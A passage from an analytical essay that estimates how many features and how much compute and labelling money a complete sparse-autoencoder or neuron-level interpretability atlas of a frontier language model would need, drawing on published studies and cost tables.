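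Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary only divide up what smaller dictionaries already had, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each about something narrower. Because of splitting, a company that keeps enlarging its dictionaries may never reach a point where new features stop appearing.

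If every feature in the smallest dictionary had split into eleven, the resulting features would account for about 11 million of the 12 million live features in the largest. They clearly didn't all do this, because the larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. But the published examples don't show how much of the growth came from splitting and how much from finding new features. Splitting also has no obvious stopping point, because a topic like San Francisco can always be divided further.

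Another problem, feature absorption, makes labels less reliable without necessarily adding to their number. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a failure in which other features capture part of a concept that should belong to one main feature. The Arabic-script feature from the first section, which does not fire on the prefix "al-", may be an example. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for Arabic script and a specific one for "al-". The sparsity penalty is lower if the specific feature's direction also includes the Arabic-script part, because one feature can then fire instead of two, as with the blue square. The general feature stops firing on "al-", so the label "Arabic script" has an exception that it doesn't mention. Someone searching the list for a dangerous concept would have to find every feature that had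 absorbed part of it.

More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 35% of the variation for Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can test how much this matters by replacing the real activation with the dictionary's reconstruction while the model runs, then measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually makes a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing. He also warned that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and the prediction loss might still rise by only a small fraction of a unit.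 Neel Nanda broadly agreed in a reply, but said it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing. Newer dictionaries may do better than the ones Bushnaq had in mind.

The unexplained part might consist of a huge number of very rare features, or it might have a structure that a list of directions describes badly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies the second possibility. For example, the time of day is cyclical, so a model could represent it as a ring of points instead of a single direction. Such a curved family of activations is called a feature manifold.

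Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature covered its own arc, and shorter arcs made the loss slightly lower. The loss could keep falling until dozens of features covered the circle. The extra features in a large dictionary might therefore divide common circles into shorter arcs, while rare concepts still had no features.

Their model treats training as a way of sharing out N features. If concept *i* is present with probability *p*ᵢ and gets *n*ᵢ features, the total loss is

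Σᵢ *p*ᵢ L(*n*ᵢ), with *p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^−(1+α) and L(*n*) = *n*^−β

A large α means that concepts get rarer quickly down the list, and a large β means that extra features for the same concept soon stop helping. The number of concepts the dictionary covers grows in proportion to N when β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 6.8 times as many concepts, so the number of concepts covered per feature falls as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, a single curved family took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts.

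Michaud and colleagues say they don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they let their toy activations vary in strength as well as position, the autoencoders did not split them into many narrow features, and the loss soon levelled off. If real activations are like that, curved families may not inflate the count much. But a developer who paid for 34 million features at every layer could not tell from that number alone how many concepts the features represented.

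### Training the same dictionary twice

A fixed list should come out roughly the same each time someone makes it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers training starts from. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Features also differed between runs at several layers of three models, with two datasets and several types of autoencoder. At 30% overlap, two runs together contain about 1.7 times as many different features as one, so repeating the training makes the list longer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not an exhaustive list of the features the model really uses.

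The 30% figure is not fixed. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, a very small open model. Their autoencoders kept a fixed number *k* of features active on each token, and they trained three from different random starts for each value of *k*. They called a feature stable if both of the other runs had a feature pointing within about 46 degrees of it, which is close in a space with 512 dimensions.

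After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of the features were stable with *k* = 64, about 56% with *k* = 128, and only 3% with *k* = 256. Most features in the *k* = 256 dictionaries hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Longer training greatly increased the share of stable features at the lower values of *k*. All the runs used the same text in the same order, which probably made the dictionaries more alike.

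Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features had a strict one-to-one match in the larger run. For a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens, the figure was 29%. Two dictionaries can therefore score almost equally well on reconstruction, the usual measure, with mostly different features, so a company could not treat good reconstruction as a sign that its list of features had stopped changing.

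This looks very bad for the idea of a complete list, but some evidence about the unstable features is more encouraging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment across many runs, models and dictionary sizes to estimate how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features accounted for most of the dictionaries' ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and many responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also lay in small regions of activation space that did reappear from run to run. Different runs seem to find the same regions but divide them into features differently, much as two people can describe positions on the same tabletop with different pairs of axes.

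Lim and colleagues found that a developer might be able to tell which features are stable by training only one dictionary. Features with many close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected isolated features to recur because every run would have to find them. Crowded regions may hold important concepts to which every run devotes many features. The matches do not seem to be accidents of crowding, because matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the next-best matches did not. A simple classifier using six statistics from a single run, including how crowded the feature is, could rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. It worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

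A company could use this to save money by labelling only the stable features. If 30% of the 1.2 billion live features in the reference case were stable, the list would shrink to 360 million, and most of the omitted features would have little effect. That sounds like a good trade for an atlas but a terrible one for Olah's safety argument, because a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off) would depend on the sort of rare surface pattern that many unstable features respond to.

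### Counting neurons instead

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself. There are also far fewer of them. If each of the 100 layers in the reference case has 40,000 neurons, the model has 4 million, which is 850 times fewer than 3.4 billion features and 300 times fewer than the 1.2 billion live ones.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. These models have more neurons relative to the size of the part that runs for each token, so the saving could be smaller. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model in which Tigges and colleagues studied neurons, is a mixture of experts. Its published configuration has 40 layers, each with 256 experts of 512 neurons and one more expert of the same size that is always on. That is 131,584 neurons per layer, or about 5.3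 million in total. A dictionary of 34 million features at each of the 40 layers would have 1.36 billion features in total, about 260 times the number of neurons.

A frontier model would have more neurons, but there is a limit set by its size. In models like Qwen's, a neuron has three lists of weights, two for reading the activation and one for writing its output, and each list is as long as the activation. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 10,000 numbers in each activation therefore has room for at most 2 trillion / 30,000 neurons, or about 67 million. (Applied to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 2,048 numbers in each activation, the same sum gives 5.7 million, close to the true figure.)

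| What someone would label | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 100-layer model | 100 × 40,000 | 4 million |
| Neurons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 × 257 × 512 | 5.3 million |
| Neurons, 2-trillion-parameter model | 2 trillion / (3 × 10,000) | at most 67 million |
| Live features, reference case | 35% of 3.4 billion | 1.2 billion |
| All features, reference case | 100 × 34 million | 3.4 billion |
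| Live features, if once-in-a-billion concepts are to have one | 100 × 1 billion | 100 billion |

There could be a few times more labels than neurons. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things. Cammarata therefore counts each sign, or pole, separately, so 4 million neurons become 8 million units. He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Even with a generous allowance for second and third meanings, the 100-layer model would need tens of millions of labels.

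### Whether neurons are good enough

This is useful only if people can understand the neurons, and older evidence suggests they mostly can't. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the labels predicted activity significantly better for features than for neurons. They also checked whether their features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata himself started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

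Better models and tools must explain some of the gap between 1.7% and 90%, but the newer work also addresses a different question. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on a neuron's strongest outputs, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3%, because these account for most of its effect. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set the weakest 92.2% of the outputs of the expert neurons to zero on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong outputs by which other neurons caused them and which ones used them. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that mattered far more than the rest.

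The neuron descriptions did well in tests, too. With only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, though, since the label "American states" would pass it for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted its predicted output, they reversed 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron fires strongly. They could also write text that made neurons fire harder than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

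Two groups outside Goodfire have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and uses them to trace how a model arrives at its output. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the token "John". In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

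A simpler reading of some of this is that neurons do have several meanings and researchers have got better at separating them. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the view that many neurons fire on several distinct patterns, and uses a team of AI agents to separate those patterns before explaining them. Its explanations matched the activity of neurons in three open models better than single-pass explanations did. The number of meanings per neuron hardly affects the cost of interpretation, as long as it is small and somebody can find them all, but it matters more for safety because a hidden trigger could be one of the rarer meanings.

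*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed criticism of the Goodfire results, points out that the sparsity figures all come from one model. The post reports the same kind of measurement for 23 open models, giving the share of neurons each must keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

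If 286,000 neurons are spread over the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, each layer has about 4,600 on average. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. This comparison makes the dictionaries look better than they are, because they leave more of the model's behaviour unexplained. It still suggests that switching to neurons would make the list much shorter and each explanation longer, unless most of those 4,600 neurons don't matter for the question being studied.

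The post also questions how clean the Goodfire model is. The model kept 7.8% of its active neurons, or about 18% counting the always-on expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Neurons inside experts may look selective partly because the model sends similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is.

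Bushnaq's warning about dictionaries applies to neurons too. A 2.9% rise in average loss is small, but an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to something the model rarely does. testingthewaters asks for tests on very unusual text: jailbreaks, gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence supports claims only about how neurons behave on typical text.

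Both counts may be right about different things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to use superposition in the running total that each layer passes to the next, but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the running total. In the 100-layer example, 4 million neurons write to a running total of perhaps 10,000 numbers. Dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the running total, which also carries what the attention steps write there, whereas a list of neurons leaves the attention steps out.

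Labeling every neuron also wouldn't show what the model knows. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could make sense of them, but only by looking at them together.

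## The computing needed to find the features

Unlike neurons, a model's features have to be computed before anyone can label them. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that finding all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing than training the model had, and that the field would need far more efficient algorithms. Anthropic told general readers that the computing required would "vastly exceed" that used to train the model. The company gave no calculation, but other teams have since published enough information to attempt one.

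### What one dictionary costs

A sparse autoencoder is mostly two large tables of numbers, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. If each activation has *d* numbers and the dictionary has *n* features, each table has *d* × *n* entries. For every token of training text, a simple program goes through a table of this size six times. Two of these passes encode the activation and rebuild it, and the other four work out how to correct the result. Each pass takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 2*dn* operations, so training on *T* tokens takes

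operations = 12 × *d* × *n* × *T*

Figures from Google DeepMind fit this formula well. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of 131,072 features, running at 50.8% of their maximum speed. If the activations came from Gemma 2 9B, each contained 3,584 numbers, and the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations, about 52% of the most that eight such chips can do in 45 milliseconds.

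Most of these operations are multiplications by zero, because only a few features are active on any token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse kernels, low-level routines written at OpenAI that skip the inactive features. The encoder's first pass must still compute every feature to determine which ones are active. That pass takes 2*dn* operations, so sparse kernels can reduce the number of operations by a factor of six at most. The speedup is probably somewhat smaller, since chips tend to run sparse kernels less efficiently than plain multiplication.

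### What OpenAI learned from GPT-4

With these routines, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens of text. They did not have enough computing to keep training until the dictionary stopped improving. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing. This is only slightly better than Bushnaq's estimate in the last section.

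The team could train smaller dictionaries until they stopped improving, and measured how many tokens this took. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about 57% more tokens. Because the computing per token also grows with *n*, the total computing slightly more than triples. The team points out that this can't continue forever. If the number of tokens always grows more slowly than the dictionary, there will eventually be almost no training examples for each feature.

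They also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of a fully trained GPT-4 dictionary with *n* features, *k* of them active on each token:

L(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

An error of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average activation. The right-hand term does not contain *n*, so a larger dictionary can't reduce it. With 128 active features, the formula simplifies to about 2.14 × *n*^−0.22 + 0.18. At that setting, a dictionary of 34 million features would leave 22% of the variation unexplained, one with a billion would leave 20%, and no dictionary would get below about 18%.

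The billion-feature figure is an extrapolation far beyond anything the team trained, and average error is a poor measure of how well rare concepts are captured. The figure is still a reason to doubt that more computing would eliminate the unexplained part. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of that part may be noise.

Only 7% of their 16 million features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. To keep features alive, the team started the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. The extra term adds only about 10% to the computing. But at 7% dead, the reference case would have about 3.2 billion live features to label instead of 1.2 billion.

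### The reference case and a billion features per layer

For the reference case, suppose each activation has 10,000 numbers and each dictionary trains on 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI's did. One layer then takes

12 × 10,000 × 34 million × 40 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

and 100 layers take 1.6 × 10²⁵. With perfect sparse kernels, the total would be 2.7 × 10²⁴. This is a slightly generous estimate, because 40 billion tokens were not enough even for 16 million features. By the growth rate above, a dictionary twice that size would need about 63 billion tokens just to be equally well trained, which would add 57% to the cost.

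Frontier developers rarely publish how much computing their models take, so this comparison also needs an assumption. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 2 trillion parameters on every token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The reference case would take 3.4% of this, or 0.6% with sparse kernels. A real frontier run could easily be several times larger or smaller, but the dictionaries would still take much less computing than the model unless the run were very small.

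This may seem surprising, because the dictionaries are enormous. Each would have 680 billion parameters, and all 100 together would have 68 trillion, 34 times as many as the model. They are affordable because they need so little text. Like the model, they take about six operations per parameter per token, so

dictionary computing / model computing = (dictionary parameters / model parameters) × (dictionary tokens / model tokens)

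In the reference case this is 34 × 1/1,000, or 3.4%.

The frequency rule in the last section requires about a billion features per layer for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. Dictionaries of that size would have 1,000 times as many parameters as the model. If the text grows as *n*^0.65, they would need 360 billion tokens and about nine times as much computing as the model took. That might be too little text, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would come up only 360 times. If the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features, the dictionaries would need about 1.2 trillion tokens and 29 times the model's computing.

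The conversion to dollars assumes a chip that has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, runs at 40% of that speed, and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the model itself costs about $670 million.

| Dictionaries for 100 layers | Tokens | Simple program | Perfect sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million features per layer | 40 billion | $23 million (3.4% of the model's computing) | $3.8 million (0.6%) |
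| 1 billion per layer, text grows as *n*^0.65 | 360 billion | $6 billion (9 times) | $1 billion (1.5 times) |
| 1 billion per layer, text grows in proportion | 1.2 trillion | $20 billion (29 times) | $3.3 billion (5 times) |

Anthropic's statement therefore looks right for a complete list of features, if such a list needs something like a billion features per layer. It does not apply to the reference case, which takes a manageable amount of computing because it leaves so much out. The statement was probably also less surprising in 2024, when models were smaller. For a model trained with only 10²⁵ operations, dictionaries with the reference case's dimensions would have taken more computing to train than the model itself.

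### Collecting and storing the activations

Before training the dictionaries, a company has to run the model on the text and record its activations. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations for 40 billion tokens. One run yields the activations for every layer, so the whole step costs about $220,000 at the prices above, roughly as much as training the dictionary for one layer.

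Storage could easily cost more. At two bytes per number, the activations take up

40 billion tokens × 10,000 numbers × 100 layers × 2 bytes = 80 petabytes

At $20 per terabyte per month, storing all of this data would cost $1.6 million a month. The data for 360 billion tokens would take up 720 petabytes and cost about $14 million a month to store.

A company can avoid most of this by training the dictionaries while the model runs and throwing the activations away. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs because they calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again, though they say the exact numbers depend on the model and the equipment. They also wanted to be able to retrain dictionaries with different settings whenever they liked.

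In the reference case, storing one layer's activations costs about $16,000 a month, much less than running the model again, so storage makes sense for a team that expects to retrain a few layers several times. But a team that already knows its settings and can train all 100 dictionaries at once would save money by not storing activations. Lieberum and colleagues make the same exception for settings known in advance.

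Storage also has to be fast. Sparse autoencoders process activations so quickly that training just one for Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gigabyte per second from disk. Google DeepMind built shared servers so that several training jobs could share each read.

### What real projects have used

*Gemma Scope* has more than 400 dictionaries, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Together they contain more than 30 million features, slightly fewer than one layer of the reference case has. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and *Gemma Scope* used over 20% as much computing. That is at least 6 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $90,000 at the prices above.

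Lieberum and colleagues list the size, location and training text of each dictionary, which allows a second check on the formula. They released over 2,000 dictionaries because they trained about five versions of each of the 400, with different numbers of active features. Adding up 12*dnT* over the list and multiplying by five gives about 6 × 10²², almost exactly what the team reported.

The reference case assumes one dictionary per layer, trained once with the right settings. A company that made five versions of each dictionary, as Google DeepMind did, would pay $19 million to $113 million instead of $3.8 million to $23 million. Also covering three places within each layer would roughly triple that cost.

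Open projects since then have mostly covered more models and layers, without coming close to 34 million features per layer:

| Project | Largest dictionary available at every layer | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* (2024) | 131,000 features (Gemma 2 9B) | over 20% of GPT-3's computing; about 20 petabytes stored |
| *Llama Scope* (2024) | 131,000 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 256 dictionaries |
| *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) | 262,000 (all Gemma 3 models) | about 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters |
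| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | 131,000 (two mixture-of-experts models) | every layer of seven models |
| Reference case | 34 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations; 80 petabytes; 68 trillion parameters |

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) has about 21 million features, in dictionaries of two sizes trained at four positions in each of the model's 32 layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has about 37 million across all its models and versions. Its largest dictionaries are among the largest open ones of 2026 that cover every layer of a model. Each is 1/256 the size of a dictionary in the reference case. The team used the same extra loss term as OpenAI and reports almost no dead features.

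Storage is the most reassuring part of the comparison, since *Gemma Scope 2* used more of it than the reference case needs. This is because storage depends on the amount of text and the number of layers, not the number of features. But *Gemma Scope 2* trained about a trillion parameters in total, only about one and a half times as many as a single layer of the reference case would have.

Smaller groups can struggle to train even modest dictionaries. With 14 GPUs, He and colleagues made the Qwen3 dictionaries described in the first section, covering every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one. They call training a full suite for large models highly resource-intensive. An outside auditor who wanted a frontier-scale atlas would probably need the developer to build it, even if the developer allowed access to the activations.

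### Ways to lower the bill

Training on less text looks like the easiest way to reduce the computing needed. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons on Qwen3-8B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984 for preserving the model's predictions, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.989. Automatic scores for the labels were also close, at 0.852 and 0.866.

This saving is less attractive than it looks. Scores of this kind usually compare using the dictionary with deleting the activations, which damages a model so badly that almost any dictionary scores well. The OpenAI dictionary scored 98.2% on such a scale, even though it left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model with a tenth of the training. Dictionaries trained on less text can also have mostly different features, as the last section described. Training on less text might be acceptable to a company that wanted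 leads for an audit, but it would be a poor way to save money on a list meant to be complete.

Sharing dictionaries between layers is more promising. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes training one dictionary for each group of layers. If one dictionary could serve five neighbouring layers without needing more features or text, the reference case would need 20 dictionaries instead of 100 and a fifth of the computing. It would also need a fifth as many labels, which may matter more than the saving in computing.

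There is some evidence that layers overlap enough for this. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers of Gemma 3, they found features at different layers that represented roughly the same concept, and had to develop a way to leave out the duplicates. But in a simple program, the computing needed for a dictionary that covers several layers at once grows with the square of the number of layers, because each feature can contribute to the reconstruction at every layer. Sparse kernels reduce this to roughly proportional growth. Even so, the team trained dictionaries spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, and used four layers at a time for the others.

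The largest possible saving would come from changing the encoder. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models, in which a small router would choose which sections of the dictionary to use for each activation. This would shorten the encoder pass, which sparse kernels can't do. If the router chose one section in a hundred and missed nothing important, the computing for a billion features per layer could fall from about $1 billion to about $10 million, plus the cost of running the router and moving data between chips. Nobody has shown this at anything near that scale, and the dictionary could miss additional features when the router chose the wrong section. The design also wouldn't reduce the amount of text needed.

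Templeton and colleagues also hoped to learn rare features from less text by using information about how each part of an activation affects the model's output, which would reduce the other half of the computing cost.

### What to redo when the model changes

A company wouldn't have to pay the full amount for every version of a model, because a dictionary trained on one version often works on others, as the first section described. He, Shu and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the chat version, except at the last layer. At a middle layer, substituting the dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The team warns that predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors, so the lower figure doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better.

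When McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma 3 dictionaries for the chat versions, they used real users' prompts and had the Gemma models write the responses, so they needed new activations as well. If fine-tuning takes a tenth of the original text, updating the reference case would cost between $0.4 million and $2.3 million per version. The features would also stay close to the old ones, making it easier to keep the old labels.

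The choice of text may cause more trouble than the change in the model. Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on ordinary text with no chat dialogues. OpenAI used excerpts of only 64 tokens, which its researchers thought might be too short to show the most interesting behaviour. The *Llama Scope* dictionaries were trained on excerpts of up to 1,024 tokens, and when He, Shu and colleagues tried them on documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error near the end was 12% higher than on the training data. This increase is small, but current models can work for hours on one task and produce far longer records. An atlas for such a model should include text from that kind of work, and each version of the model would produce different text.

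If the company trains a new model from scratch, it has to pay the full cost of finding the features again, or more if the new model is larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and that adding features reduces the error more slowly in them. If the activations were twice as wide and each layer had twice as many features, the dictionaries would cost about six times as much, not counting any extra layers.

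## What machine labelling costs

Training the dictionaries for the reference case would cost roughly $4 million to $23 million. Labelling their 3.4 billion features with a language model could cost less than $3 million or more than $1 billion. Writing the labels is cheaper than testing them, and the total depends mostly on how thoroughly the company tests each one.

### Three ways to test a label

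In July 2024, EleutherAI, whose open labelling pipeline is described in the first section, measured that a language model used about 960 tokens of input and 30 of output to write a label. Extra effort at this stage did not help much. When asked to reason step by step, the model tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

If a feature is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Researchers have three main ways to check labels for these errors.

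In simulation, a second model reads the label and a passage and predicts how active the feature is on every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity. OpenAI used this method for its GPT-2 neurons in 2023. The method can score broad labels too highly, because a model that predicted activity on every "stop" could still get a high correlation.

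In detection, the scoring model uses the label to pick which of several whole passages activate the feature. The broad label would lose points here, because the model would wrongly pick a passage like "stop at the corner".

In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model identifies the passages with the right tokens marked. This can expose a label that describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it.

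EleutherAI's token counts show how much the choice matters. The scoring figures are for five test passages:

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 963 | 30 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | $96,000 |

Simulation costs 38 times as much as detection because the scoring model writes a number for every token instead of one answer per passage. Simulation also needs longer instructions, with more worked examples.

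In a cheaper form of simulation, the scoring model writes almost nothing. Researchers put a blank after every token and read the probability the model gives to each possible number there. Paulo and colleagues estimated that this would cost $3,600 per 100,000 features, using Llama 70b as the scorer and 100 test passages per feature, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. But the companies that sell access to the best closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so an outsider using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have to pay for the slow version, at $219,100 per 100,000 features, or $7.4 billion for the reference case. A developer scoring labels with its own model would have access to the probabilities.

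The cheapest test uses a small model to convert the label and the passages into lists of numbers. Software then checks whether the label's list is closer to those of the active passages than to those of the inactive ones, so the test needs no judgment from a language model. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this costs $50 per 100,000 features and suggest using it for a first sorting of good labels from bad.

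### What else changes the price

In its best-known estimates, EleutherAI put the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. These estimates cover a label and a test on only five passages for each feature. In its own experiments, EleutherAI used 70 passages per feature for each kind of test. At that number, the detection test alone would cost 3.6 cents per feature at the Claude price, and the bill for the reference case would rise from $19 million to about $130 million.

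The choice of model can affect the cost as much as the number of passages. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which compares labels written in a structured pattern language with ordinary ones, an ordinary label cost about $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. But Paulo and colleagues found that labels from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than labels from Llama 3.1 70b, though they had not tuned their prompts for Claude.

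A company can also pay to have the label revised. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent that does this. It writes 12 passages that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model under study, and rewrites the label based on any wrong predictions. Four rounds took 13 calls to GPT-4o mini and cost $0.0061 per feature, 34 times as much as a single attempt. A revised label was the best one for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and for about 80% with two stronger models.

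Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also calculate that the process would cost less than $0.13 per feature with a frontier model. That is probably too low, because the calculation assumes about 9,900 tokens per feature, most of them input, while the measured runs used about 16,900. The same method gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, a third of what the runs actually cost. If the frontier estimate is too low by the same factor, the true cost is about $0.41 per feature.

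The most expensive measured example comes from biology. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts the structure of proteins. About 40 times per feature, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 four protein fragments on which the feature was active and one on which it generally was not, and asked for the odd one out. The tests cost $28.76 for 141 features, or about $420 for the full dictionary of 2,048 at the same rate. Neither figure includes writing labels.

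About two-thirds of that money went on the judge's written output, but shortening the output made the judge much less accurate. When Jedryszek and Crook allowed only 16 tokens per answer, the judge was right 17% of the time on features known to track a single amino acid, which is no better than guessing. With 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time. Their first estimate of the output was less than half the true amount because they had based it on features that were easy to interpret. On confusing features, the judge often kept writing until it reached the limit. Pricing a random sample of features first would therefore give a better estimate for a large dictionary.

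Scoring can also cost much less with a model that chooses among preset answers instead of generating text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested Jev, a commercial model of this type. At 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features with Jev would cost $58 for detection, about a tenth of the Llama price, and $931 for simulation, about a quarter. Jev does not seem to be much worse at the task. In simulations of 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the neurons' real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. But two open models of the same type did no better with the right labels than with shuffled ones, so not every model with this design is a usable scorer.

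### The bill for the reference case

The table multiplies these prices by 3.4 billion. It also includes a mid-priced estimate from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 to write labels and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to check them. The paper uses the price to argue for labelling only the features that matter for a given task.

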